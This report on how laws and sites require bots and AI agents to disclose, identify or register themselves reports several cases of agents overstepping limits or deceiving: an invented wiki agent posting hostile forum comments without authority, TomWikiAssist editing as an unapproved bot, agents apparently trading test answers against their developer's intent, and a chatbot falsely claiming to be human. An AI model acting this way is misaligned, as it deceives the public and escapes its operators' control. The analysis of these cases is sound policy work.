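# Identifying and licensing autonomous AI agents that act online

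## What bots and AI agents are, and what it means to identify or license one

A bot is a program that acts through an online account, or sends requests to a website, without a person deciding each action. Search engines run bots to read web pages, shops run them to watch competitors' prices, and Wikipedia's volunteer editors run them to repair links and undo vandalism. An AI agent is a bot that uses an AI model to choose its own steps towards a goal.

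Websites and some governments were asking for automated accounts to be labeled or registered well before AI agents became common. Some rules require only a label, while others require the operator to be identified or to get permission before running the program. AI agents now use the same sites under the same rules, several of which were written for simpler programs.

### One task, done by a bot and by an agent

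Suppose a wiki about writers has 400 pages filed under "Novellists", with one l too many.

A fixed-task bot corrects a misspelled category by following a rule that its operator wrote beforehand. It opens each page on a list, replaces the exact text of the misspelled category and saves the page. If a help page lists "Novellists" as an example of a common misspelling, the bot will wrongly correct it, but anyone who reads the rule can predict this.

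An AI agent instead gets a one-sentence instruction, such as "make sure the writers are in the right categories". It opens a page, finds that the subject wrote two novels and thirty plays, checks an obituary, and moves the page to "Playwrights". On another page it finds a radio dramatist with no suitable category and creates one. If a human editor reverses the change, the agent processes the editor's comment and responds, perhaps with an apology, an argument or the same edit again. The agent's edits may also differ between runs, even with the same instruction.

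On many of the 400 pages, the two programs will make the same correction and leave the same line in the wiki's public history. They differ in what somebody could have known beforehand. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that an observer could mostly list the permitted actions and ways of failing of older automation when it was designed, but that nobody can do this for agents. So an approver can read the spelling bot's rule, but has to judge the agent by its goal, tools and past behaviour. Gizmodo reported on one such agent, TomWikiAssist, which according to its own blog had instructions to edit Wikipedia but picked the articles itself, until editors blocked it as an unapproved bot.

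Many programs fall between bots and agents. A script might visit the same 400 pages in a fixed order and ask an AI model whether the writer on each page is a novelist or a playwright. The model makes a judgement, but a person has set every step, so the script is still a bot. A chatbot is not an agent either. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, whereas an agent running on the same model calls tools, keeps information from one context to the next and carries out a task in many steps.

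Researchers who need a firmer test have written one. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, admitted a product to their survey only if it met four criteria of agency:

- It makes consequential decisions without continuous input from its user.
- It pursues high-level goals, which in practice meant at least three tool calls in a row on its own.
- It can change things in its environment, which required write access to a computer.
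- It copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

The last criterion suits a survey of general-purpose products but would work poorly in a rulebook. It might exclude an agent that only sorts wiki categories, even though that agent would still choose its own steps on somebody else's site.

### Who the parties are

The operator is the person or organisation that runs a bot or agent and can stop it. The developer is the company that made the model or the agent software. The user is the person whose goal the agent is pursuing. The site owner is whoever runs the website, platform or service on which the agent acts. Around them stands the affected public: people who read what an agent posts, or whose pages it alters, and who never chose to deal with it. (Legal writing often has "deployer" where this usage has "operator". Tang and Saadé use it for the organisation that configures an AI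 system, runs it in a particular setting and takes on oversight.)

The spelling bot's developer, operator and user are usually the same volunteer. With agents, these roles are split among different parties. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so an agent often has two developers, one for the model and another for the software around it.

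The operator can be hard to identify as well. ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites, runs on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI. The user can start it and OpenAI can shut it down, so each has part of the operator's role. Agents that businesses build with HubSpot's Breeze software are a joint product of HubSpot and its customer, and neither has full control or can see everything the other contributed. By contrast, a private person can run an agent alone with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in November 2025.

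It is not always clear even who can stop an agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of the 30 products. They found no documented way to stop four others, although these ran autonomously, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop all agents at once.

### Six steps that can come apart

People often use the word "identifying" for several different acts. In an invented case that helps to separate them, a librarian named Ines Moller runs an AI agent called Shelfmark on her own computer to tidy the categories on a local-history wiki.

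| Step | What it means | How Shelfmark fares on the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Telling people or sites that an account or request is automated, without necessarily saying whose it is | Passes. The account page opens with "This is an automated account". |
| Identification | Stating which agent this is and who operates it | Passes. The page gives the agent's name and links to Moller's own account. |
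| Authentication | Proving a stated identity, for example with a cryptographic signature | Fails. Anyone could open an account on another wiki and paste in the same page. |
| Registration | Entering an agent or its operator in a list that a platform or authority keeps, with no judgement on fitness | Passes. Moller filled in a form, which nobody reviews. |
| Licence | Permission that somebody grants in advance, after a check, for stated tasks, and can withdraw | Passes in part. Editors looked at fifty trial edits and allowed spelling corrections. Moller later widened the instruction, and Shelfmark began moving pages between categories. |
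| Attribution | Working out afterwards, from evidence, who operated an agent | Nobody has needed it, because the page names Moller. |

Now suppose that unsigned comments appear on a newspaper's forum, attacking an editor who had reversed Shelfmark's work. The account has a human name and no label. On the forum Shelfmark is an undeclared agent, meaning one that acts without disclosure or without the approval a site requires, and its good standing on the wiki doesn't help the forum's moderator. She notices phrases that also appear in Shelfmark's wiki notes and writes to Moller, whose logs confirm the match. The comments have now been attributed to Shelfmark, although none of the other steps had been taken on the forum.

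In September 2026, volunteers searching for stray agents traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that they could read what the agents had posted on most of the newly found sites but did not learn who was running the agents. Much of this activity has not been independently confirmed.

Fewer real products meet each harder step. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of default disclosure to users or third parties for 21 of their 30 agents. Seven publish a stable user-agent string (the line of text a program uses to name itself to a website) and the network addresses they use, which is enough for a site to recognise the product. One, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically, so a site can check each signature against a published key. These counts come from public documents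 as of the end of 2025 and from correspondence with the companies. The researchers did not test the products, so an agent may disclose more or less than its documentation suggests.

The signature proves to a web server that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which user gave the order. A person reading a comment that the agent has posted doesn't see the signature.

It is then unclear whether an identity belongs to the product, the operator or the particular copy now running. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to single instances, down to one chat session, much as aviation tracks each Boeing 747 as well as the model. Information attached to the identifier would help those dealing with the instance decide whether and how to engage. For Shelfmark, this might mean one identifier for the copy that corrects spelling under its licence and another for the copy that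 has begun moving pages.

Authentication is harder for agents than for people. A person proves an identity with something they are, have or know, such as a fingerprint, a phone or a password. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that all of these rest on a single body that persists between sessions and is hard to copy, which an agent lacks. If Moller duplicates Shelfmark, both copies hold the same password. One answer is a credential that binds the agent to its human or organisational owner, so that someone can be held responsible for it. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that others can steal or compromise an identifier, and that attackers may use identifiers to single out particular agents and their users. Labelling an agent well therefore exposes an honest operator to some risk that an operator who skips the label avoids.

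### Who needs which step

Someone arguing with a stranger on a forum mostly wants to know whether the stranger is a person. Disclosing that an account is a bot answers that question. The operator's name adds little unless the account is selling something or campaigning, because then the reader also has reason to care who is behind it.

Knowing that a flood of edits is automated does not help site owners much if they have nobody to contact, so they want identification, and authentication once impostors appear. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares an agent's identifier to the process number an operating system uses to restrict one misbehaving program without affecting the others. With a reliable identifier, a site can block one agent or put a rate limit on it (a cap on how many actions it may take in a given time). Without one, the site has to rely on cruder signs, such as a range of network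 addresses, and will sometimes block or limit human visitors too.

Companies already disagree about whether agents should identify themselves. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity, an AI search company, because its Comet browser agent did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's general position is that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user, which implies that there is no separate visitor to identify. This argument has some force when a program fetches a single page at one person's request, but much less when it can repeat the task ten thousand times overnight.

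A victim or a regulator wants somebody to hold liable, and here the first two steps may be useless, since an operator who means harm will skip them. That leaves attribution, perhaps with a register to shorten the search. Tang and Saadé define attribution as determining who carried out an action, under what authority and on whose behalf, and the forum comments show why all three parts matter. Shelfmark wrote the comments without authority, and it is unclear on whose behalf, since Moller had asked for tidy categories and would probably be appalled. Knowing the operator gives the editor a person to complain to, but it doesn't settle whether Moller, the software's developer or the model's developer should be held responsible. Tang and Saadé also observe that much of the immediate defence, such as revoking access or isolating a system, can go ahead without attribution, so site owners often don't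 need it, although courts do.

### How the question arose

The first bot on Wikipedia appeared in 2002. By 2013 one program, Lsjbot, had created a million short articles across several language editions, and other bots had moved from chores to something like policing. 3RRBot, for example, looked for editors who reversed other people's changes to an article more than three times in a day and reported them to administrators. The danger in those years was mostly that a bot would repeat a mistake quickly, and the operators were volunteers with little reason to hide. Wikipedia's bot policy suited these conditions. It asks for a separate account whose name makes the automation obvious, requires the bot's user page to identify the operator's own account prominently, and makes the operator responsible for repairs. Each bot also goes through an approval procedure before it runs.

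The 2016 US presidential election drew public attention to a different kind of operator, who ran automated Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary voters and amplified political messages. Because these operators wanted their accounts to pass for many separate people, they would not voluntarily put their names on a user page. Lawmakers turned to mandatory disclosure, most prominently in California's BOT Act of 2018, which targets bots that hide what they are in order to make a sale or influence a vote.

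Agents arrived in ordinary products several years later. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have built agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. In 2026, researchers documented thousands of agents, which they believed to be OpenAI's, using an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test, apparently against the company's intentions. Neither the wiki rules nor the election laws were written with such a case in mind, and a requirement that operators declare their agents works poorly when an operator does not know the agent is there.

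Bots' share of web traffic is uncertain, and the headline figures mislead. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, according to Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of websites. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives 53% of web traffic for 2025, up from 51% the year before. Nobody observes all web traffic and there is no standard way to measure it, so the two figures need not agree.

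Neither is a count of agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, announces that "agent traffic" has crossed a threshold, but the figure it gives is the share of all non-human traffic. In its breakdown of crawlers, the bots that read pages in bulk, 52% of requests are for training AI models. Those crawlers collect text and do not edit wikis or argue with people. The security firm HUMAN Security measured growth of 7,851% in a year for agents that click links and fill in forms, but *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) notes that they started from a very low base and remained a tiny percentage of the total.

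The true share is probably higher than the measured one. Detection systems count traffic that is declared as automated or matches a known pattern, and Osmonbekov notes that browser agents which imitate human behaviour routinely evade them. Six of the 30 products in the survey by Staufer and colleagues identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does.

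## Deciding which accounts a disclosure law covers

A disclosure law that covers every automated account also applies to poetry bots and flood alerts, while one limited to deliberate deceivers leaves out most AI agents. Lawmakers set the scope by deciding what counts as a bot, which purposes require disclosure, whether the operator must have meant to deceive, who must disclose, and whether the notice goes to people or to websites.

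California was the first US state to pass a bot disclosure law, the BOT Act of 2018. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California online with intent to hide that it is a bot. To break the law, the operator must also intend to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote in an election. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019.

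### What counts as a bot

SB 1001 defines a bot as an automated online account on which "all or substantially all" of the posts or actions come from something other than a person. A crawler that reads pages without logging in has no account, so the Act doesn't cover it. The Act probably doesn't cover an agent that uses its user's account either, because the user's own clicks and messages count too. The Act sets no percentage for "substantially all" and no period over which to count, so an operator who runs a political account by script but writes every fifth post herself can at least argue that it is not a bot.

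The posts must also be "not the result of a person", and the Act's definition of a person includes corporations, partnerships and governments. Under a literal reading, a company's automated posts are the result of a person, so hardly any account would be a bot. A court would be unlikely to read the Act that way, but it is still unclear whether a human must write a post, approve it, or only instruct the agent for the post to count as the result of a person. AI agents arguably fit the definition better than the bots of 2018 did, because nobody chooses an agent's words in advance.

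### Purpose and intent

Whether SB 1001 covers an account depends mostly on a two-part intent test. The operator must intend to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity, and must do so in order to deceive them about the content of the communication. Suppose a furniture shop's chat assistant signs its messages "Emma" and makes only true statements about a sofa and its price. The shop has hidden that Emma is a program, but it is doubtful that the shop has deceived anyone about the content. The case against the shop would be much stronger if it had scripted Emma to say that she owns the same sofa.

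The law firm Cooley suggested that intent to impersonate a human might be easier to prove than it looks, because a plaintiff might only need evidence that a company chose a bot that people could reasonably mistake for a person and did not disclose it. That evidence would show that the company hid the bot's identity, but would not obviously show that it deceived anyone about the content. Cooley's caution makes sense because it was advising businesses for which a label costs less than a lawsuit.

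Under the Act, the intent must also belong to the person using the bot. This requirement mattered little when bots posted what their operators had written. But an AI agent can tell a stranger that it is human without anyone having planned the lie, and then nobody may have had the required intent.

The limit to sales and votes can be read broadly. Cooley pointed out that a customer-service bot which suggests renewing a subscription could fall within it. A bot can also influence a vote without endorsing a candidate. The Russians whom US prosecutors charged over the 2016 election, for example, had also used bots to post about race and immigration. Still, a bot that befriends lonely people, spreads a rumour about a neighbour or quarrels with wiki editors is usually outside the Act, even if its operator tries to pass it off as human.

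As Cooley read the Act, it does not require anyone to label a bot, but an operator who does so clearly and conspicuously avoids liability under it. This safe harbour does not extend to other laws, so a seller whose labelled bot misrepresents a product can still face a claim for unfair business practices.

### Who owes the duty, and the ten-million-visitor threshold

SB 1001 puts the disclosure duty on the person who uses the bot. A developer that only supplies the software probably does not "use" it, and the Act does not specify how to divide responsibility when a company hosts an agent and a customer instructs it.

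The Act sets no minimum size for the websites it covers. The offence applies to conduct "online", which the Act defines as any public-facing website or application, so a deceptive sales bot is as unlawful on a forum with 300 members as on Facebook. Summaries often get this wrong. *California kicks bots off of social media* (Blum, 2018) said that the law covers only sites with at least 10 million US visitors a month, which it put at a couple of hundred. That figure comes from the definition of "online platform", a term that appears only in a clause relieving the service providers of such platforms of any duty. Legislative staff have also confused the two terms. *Bots* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarised existing law as covering accounts "on an online platform" that mimic a person, but neither element is in the Act's definition of a bot.

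The Act puts duties on site owners only if they run bots themselves, so small sites hardly need an exemption. But a very large platform that runs its own deceptive bots could try to claim the exemption, while a small one could not. The size threshold is probably left over from earlier drafts, which did put duties on platforms.

### How objections narrowed the text in 2018

Senator Robert Hertzberg's bill was much broader at first. The March version covered any bot that misled people about what it was, on any subject, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018). It would have required platforms to let users report bots, to respond promptly to those reports and to send regular reports to the state's Attorney General.

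The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, asked Hertzberg to withdraw the bill. In a letter of 21 May, EFF (2018) argued that a general labelling rule would burden harmless speech by bots, such as one that tweeted poetry without identifying itself as a bot and a satirical one that baited people who can't resist an argument. Some artists' work depends on the audience not knowing whether a person or a program is behind it, so a label would spoil it. EFF also argued that the First Amendment requires courts to closely scrutinize any law that compels people to speak.

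EFF's second concern was anonymity. It thought officials would struggle to enforce the rule without finding out who was behind an account, even though the "bot" label itself doesn't identify anyone. People who publish through bots may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

The most practical objection concerned platforms. By May the bill gave them 72 hours to decide whether a reported account was a bot and then label or remove it. EFF replied that platforms would have to guess from network addresses, mouse movements and typing rhythm. Those clues could misidentify people who use privacy tools or who dictate text because of a disability. They would be little help in classifying a "centaur", an account that a human and a machine run together. People could also abuse the reporting system to silence opponents.

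Hertzberg's office conceded most of these points. The enacted law has no reporting system or deadline, and it covers only deception meant to influence sales or votes. EFF called the removal of the reporting provision a crucial victory. An EFF technologist told Techdirt that the original bill would have outlawed the chatbot Olivia Taters merely for lacking a clear label.

The narrower law almost completely met the objection about art, and it met the objection about platforms by removing their duty. But it required nobody to look for undeclared bots, and a bot with no commercial or electoral aim could still pose as a person.

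### AB 410 and the duty to answer truthfully

Assembly Bill 410, which Assembly Member Wilson introduced in February 2025, would have removed the need to prove either an intent to deceive or a link to sales or votes. The Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate that August. The version that reached the Senate would have required a person who used a bot to communicate autonomously to make sure that it did three things, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) lists:

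- disclose that it was a bot when it first communicated with someone;
- answer truthfully if that person later asked whether it was a bot or a human;
- refrain from trying to mislead anyone about the matter.

The committee's analysis illustrates the need for a duty to answer truthfully with a test by the magazine WIRED. Meta had released a chatbot named Max, modelled on the chef Roy Choi, and displayed a notice that AI generated its messages. When a reporter asked Max whether it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" Meta's notice would probably have been enough to comply with SB 1001. AB 410 would have made the operator responsible for the bot's false answer, whether or not anyone had intended it.

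The bill covered only accounts and applications that a reasonable person could take for a human being, which left out cartoon characters in video games. The word "autonomously" also exempted bots with some form of human oversight. The Assembly committee compared this exemption to a 2024 California law that drops the AI disclaimer on a message to a patient when a licensed health worker has reviewed it. Neither committee defined how much oversight is enough, which left open whether the exemption would apply when an employee approves 600 messages an hour and so oversees them only in name.

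In a change that received little attention, the final definition of a bot covered only accounts whose posts are substantially all "the outputs of" generative AI. A script that posts prewritten lines while posing as a voter uses no generative AI, so it would no longer have counted as a bot under the Act, even though accounts of that kind had prompted the 2018 law.

EFF again objected that a rule for all chatbots, deceptive or not, serves no significant government interest and violates the First Amendment. The Assembly committee's staff answered that a traditional program can only deliver its programmer's message, whereas nobody decides in advance what a generative model will write. They relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 Supreme Court case, that constitutional protection may weaken as a machine's output becomes less closely connected to human choices. They added that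 the bill did not restrict what a bot could talk about.

This reply is strongest for an agent that picks its own words and targets, and weaker for a bot someone has carefully tuned to express their own opinions. The staff conceded that such a case might implicate that person's rights. Barrett was also writing only for herself, so her suggestion does not bind lower courts.

A member of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, had built a bot that posted a notice whenever surveillance technology appeared on a Bay Area council's agenda. That bot was open about being automated, but the group expected whistleblowers to use bots too, and thought the 2018 Act was right to link disclosure to deception. A requirement to admit automation would not by itself expose a whistleblower, but one could be exposed if a prosecutor had to identify the bot's operator to collect a penalty.

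### Rules in New Jersey, Utah, Germany and the European Union

In 2020, New Jersey enacted an offence nearly identical to California's, focused on deceptive bots meant to influence sales or votes, so its law has largely the same gaps as SB 1001.

Utah's 2024 law, which the legislature narrowed in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer to disclose it when the consumer clearly asks whether she is dealing with a person. Members of regulated occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it unprompted when the exchange is high-risk, for instance when it involves health information and the consumer might rely on the answer for a significant decision. The law doesn't require proof of intent to deceive, but a customer who doesn't suspect anything won't ask, and the rule doesn't apply outside consumer dealings.

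Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the country's sixteen states in force since November 2020, covers social networks and applies even without a commercial aim or deceit. Anyone who offers automated posts or messages there must mark them as automated if the account appears to be meant for use by a human being. The rule therefore doesn't cover an account that plainly presents itself as a weather service. The treaty also counts a post as automated when a program sends out material that someone prepared earlier. Social networks must ensure that such posts are marked, whereas California's lawmakers dropped every platform duty from SB 1001.

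Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, puts the duty of disclosure on the provider, roughly the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. The provider must design any system intended to interact directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. The duty applies whatever the system's purpose, and even if the software is open source.

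Placing the duty on the provider works well for agents in one respect, because one company can build disclosure into a product that a million people run. But an operator can switch the disclosure off. Article 50(1) places no duty on that operator, and the AI Act's duties for those who deploy AI systems do not cover purely personal use. It is also unclear how broadly the phrase "intended to interact directly" applies. A chatbot clearly qualifies, but a browser agent is built to serve a user who knows what it is, and it may write to strangers only occasionally.

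### Disclosure to websites

Laws about crawlers require disclosure to a site owner instead of to a person in conversation. The most prominent is the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9915. The text that Lee's office published, U.S. Congress' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), treats a bot as a stealth bot if it visits a website without first disclosing its identity and purpose. In particular, a bot must give:

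- a valid and accurate user-agent string;
- its specific nature and purpose, including the proposed use of the page's content, such as search indexing or AI training, at the time it requests access and in a format the site owner can read.

Running a bot without a label would not be unlawful by itself. The bill would forbid running a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a site's technical or commercial operation. It would also forbid intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service. An unlabeled crawler that reads forty pages a day would break neither rule, as long as it did not pose as a person for an AI service.

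The definition of a bot is much wider than the prohibitions. It covers software that "otherwise accesses a website" and lists AI agents by name, but it doesn't require the software to be automated. It also lists the "user agent", a technical term that includes ordinary web browsers. Read literally, the law treats a person's browser as a bot, and as a stealth bot too, because browsers don't disclose what their users plan to do with a page. Only the condition about burdening the site keeps normal browsing lawful. That condition can also be read broadly, because a publisher might argue that an assistant that summarises its articles burdens its *commercial* operation by taking away readers.

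The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and that limit would rise with inflation. State attorneys general could sue for damages on behalf of their residents. The bill gives site owners no right to sue. It also does not authorise the Commission to issue regulations, so no agency would set a standard format for declaring a purpose. Site owners could each expect a different format until courts or industry settled on one.

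News publishers are the main supporters of the House bill. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* reports that their trade body, the News/Media Alliance, wrote it. In July, Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026) listed Reddit and The New York Times among the backers. Executives from more than 300 publishers went to Washington in September to lobby for the bill, according to *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress* (Stan, 2026). The publishers argue that a site cannot decide which bots to block or charge until it knows what they are. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate bill of the same name on 18 November, and 131 organisations signed a letter in support, according to News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech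 Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026).

In EFF's *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, Daly and Noble (2026) acknowledge that aggressive crawlers slow sites down and sometimes knock them offline, but they object to unmasking all bots in response. Elsewhere EFF argues that anonymity is not the problem and that technical measures against excessive crawling would work better. But anonymity can undermine those measures, because a site can only slow down a crawler that it recognises, and an operator can make that difficult by spreading requests over thousands of network addresses. Still, EFF has a point that labelling a badly configured crawler does not fix it.

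Critics have a more specific fear, voiced most fully over a New York bill, that site owners would use the information against the people who disclose it. Both chambers of the state's legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act in June 2026. It applies only to crawlers that visit news sources but requires more detail than the House bill. The text from the New York State Senate requires disclosure of the software's name and version, the company behind it, and every possible use of the content. In August the Internet Archive (2026), which preserves copies of web pages, joined EFF in asking Governor Kathy Hochul for a veto. It warned that news sites could use the information to block or retaliate against archivists, journalists and researchers. It also noted that the act would do nothing for Wikipedia, which aggressive crawlers burden too.

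EFF and other civil society groups objected in a letter that news outlets could obtain subpoenas to unmask automated visitors without showing any misconduct. The House bill avoids two of these complaints because it has no such subpoena power and covers every kind of website, but it does not address the worry about retaliation. A newspaper that dislikes an archive's project could block the archive as soon as it declared its purpose. If the archive stopped declaring its purpose, it would risk a penalty whenever its crawling burdened the site.

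H.R. 9915 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and neither chamber had passed a version by early December 2026. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Similar proposals have appeared in Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah, according to Stan.

### Four hard cases

The differences between these texts show up most clearly on accounts that their drafters may not have had in mind.

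The scheduled poster belongs to a baker who writes a week of posts on Sunday and has software publish one each morning under her name. In the second case, a consultant has an AI model draft replies on her social media account, and she reads and approves each reply before sending it. The shopping agent looks for a kettle for a customer and sometimes writes to a shop's staff to ask for a discount. The encyclopedia agent corrects articles through its own account and argues with editors who reverse its changes, and its operator isn't selling anything or supporting a candidate. The answers below are interpretations of the texts, and courts might differ on several of them.

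| Text | Scheduled poster | AI drafts that a person approves | Shopping agent | Encyclopedia agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001, and New Jersey's similar law | No. A person wrote every post. | Probably not, if she really reads the drafts. | Rarely. It would need an account of its own and a customer who means to deceive the shop. | No. It has no sale or vote in view. |
| California AB 410 (never became law) | No. Generative AI wrote none of the posts. | No. The AI does not communicate autonomously. | Yes, if it writes to staff who could take it for a person. | Yes, if it writes to editors who could take it for a person. |
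| Utah | No. It uses no generative AI. | Probably not, because a person oversees each reply. | No. The duty falls on the seller. | No. There is no consumer transaction. |
| Germany's Interstate Media Treaty | Probably yes, because the account looks like a person's. | Probably not, because a person sends each reply. | No, unless it bargains on a social network from a personal account. | Probably not. An encyclopedia is hardly a social network. |
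| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | No. No AI system is involved. | Probably not. The AI deals with the consultant, not her readers. | Arguable. It depends on whether its provider intended it to write to shop staff. | Arguable, for the same reason. |
| H.R. 9915 (pending) | Only if the software burdens the site. | Only for pages that the drafting tool itself opens. | Yes, if its operator disguises it as a human visitor. | Yes, if its operator disguises it as a human editor. Otherwise only if it burdens the site. |

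The German treaty probably requires the baker to label scheduled posts that deceive nobody, while California's law does not cover the encyclopedia agent. A law modeled on the German text would be better if it exempted posts that a named person wrote and only scheduled. Almost no rule covers the consultant, because she approves the drafts, so operators have a reason to add an approval button even if nobody reads the drafts. Legislators could weaken that incentive by exempting only posts for which a named person takes responsibility.

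TomWikiAssist, an agent that edited Wikipedia until the site's editors blocked it, resembles the encyclopedia case. Of the texts in the table, AB 410 would have fit this agent best, but it never became law. H.R. 9915 would help less than its broad definition suggests, because it protects a site's technical and commercial operation, and the time volunteers spend checking an agent's edits is arguably part of neither.

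The bill's ban on burdensome stealth bots, unlike the California texts, covers anyone who causes such a bot to be deployed and does not require intent. It could reach a company that does not know where its agents have gone, like the one whose agents apparently traded test answers on a German wiki. A prosecutor would still have to show that the agents were likely to burden the wiki, even though its owners had abandoned it.

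## Writing the disclosure notice and testing its effect

Laws and site rules that require an agent to identify itself rarely supply the wording of the notice. California's BOT Act, for example, protects an operator whose disclosure is clear, conspicuous and "reasonably designed to inform" people that they are dealing with a bot, but it defines none of these terms. Operators also have a reason to write a weak notice. In several experiments, people bought less from a bot, or cooperated with it less, when it disclosed that it was a bot than when it passed for a person.

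### What "clear and conspicuous" requires

The most concrete guidance comes from advertising law. Anscombe, Sheridan and Brooks (2018), in *No Bots About It*, note that the Act's legislative history cites with approval the factors that the Federal Trade Commission uses to judge disclosures in online advertisements:

- how prominent the disclosure is, and how close it stands to the claim it relates to;
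- whether the reader can avoid it;
- whether other parts of the advertisement distract from it;
- whether it needs repeating to make sure that people see it;
- whether people can understand the language.

A court doesn't have to apply these factors to bots, but they count against some common designs. On a phone, most people read a message without opening the sender's profile, so they can easily miss a label there. A small line under the text box may disappear when the keyboard opens. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude and Character.AI both displayed their AI notices in small type in January 2026. The paper suggests that this may be intentional, since small type satisfies a transparency rule without disturbing users who want to feel immersed. Small type does little harm to somebody who opened an AI app on purpose, but it would be a poor choice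 for a shop's chat window, where a customer may expect a human clerk.

On a phone call, the agent has to speak the notice, and the listener can't go back to it. An agent that says "this is an automated call" at normal speed, before it asks for anything, probably satisfies most of the factors. Repetition is the most difficult factor to satisfy. If the person who answers passes the phone to someone else, the second person hasn't heard the notice. The agent would have to repeat it when a new voice comes on the line, and preferably again before anyone agrees to pay.

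### Where and when to put the notice

Shelfmark, the invented wiki agent, identifies itself as an AI at the top of its account page. An editor who reads one of its comments on a discussion page sees only a name and has to click it to learn more. A notice in each message reaches that editor and stays with the message when somebody copies it elsewhere. But people stop noticing a warning they see constantly. One compromise is to put the notice in the first message and repeat it whenever the reader has to decide something.

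Another approach is for an agent to disclose that it is an AI only when somebody asks. Gausen and colleagues want developers, as a minimum, to train models to answer truthfully when asked, alongside using labels. They argue that an operator can leave a label off but would find it harder to remove an answer the model learned in training. People who enjoy role-play could also carry on undisturbed until they wanted to check. Gausen and colleagues concede that this doesn't help anyone who never thinks to ask, such as a parent who hears a child's cloned voice in a kidnapping scam.

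Many people who suspect they are talking to an AI don't ask directly. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, showed 784 people in 49 countries the end of a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Another 18% were personal questions, such as whether the speaker was married, and 11% were requests for something a program might not manage, such as a video call. About 3% were attempts to trick a model into giving itself away. The remaining 37% contained no explicit probe, partly because some participants misunderstood the task. People in dating scenarios asked directly less often, probably because the question could offend a real match.

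The researchers had told all of these people to find out. In ordinary life the share who ask is probably lower, so a duty to answer truthfully works best as a backup for a notice that appears without anyone asking.

Some notices are meant for software, such as a crawler's user-agent string, signed requests, and hidden marks in AI-generated text or images. These can help a site owner or a spam filter, but people see them only if a program displays them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can remove, forge or degrade hidden marks by fairly simple means.

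### What a notice costs the operator

The largest measured loss from disclosure comes from sales calls. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured call from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers belonged to a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a bot before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, which would leave it at roughly the level of an inexperienced worker. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

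Disclosing late in the call reduced the loss of sales. A rule that leaves the timing open therefore gives firms a reason to deliver the pitch first and the notice afterwards.

A later field experiment found a much smaller loss. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports on a voice chatbot that called 11,000 drivers for YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. When it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, the probability of a response fell by about 11%. The drivers may have been more tolerant because the platform brings them work, whereas the customers in the earlier experiment were hearing a sales pitch. Both experiments predate current voice models, so neither figure reliably predicts the loss an operator would face today.

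Xu and colleagues also gave the chatbot interjections and filler words. These raised the probability of a response by more than 5.6% and made conversations 24.9% longer, and results still improved when the chatbot also disclosed its identity. That is good news for a company that wants to be honest without losing business. But a voice that hesitates like a person's also weakens the notice, which a listener may half forget a minute later.

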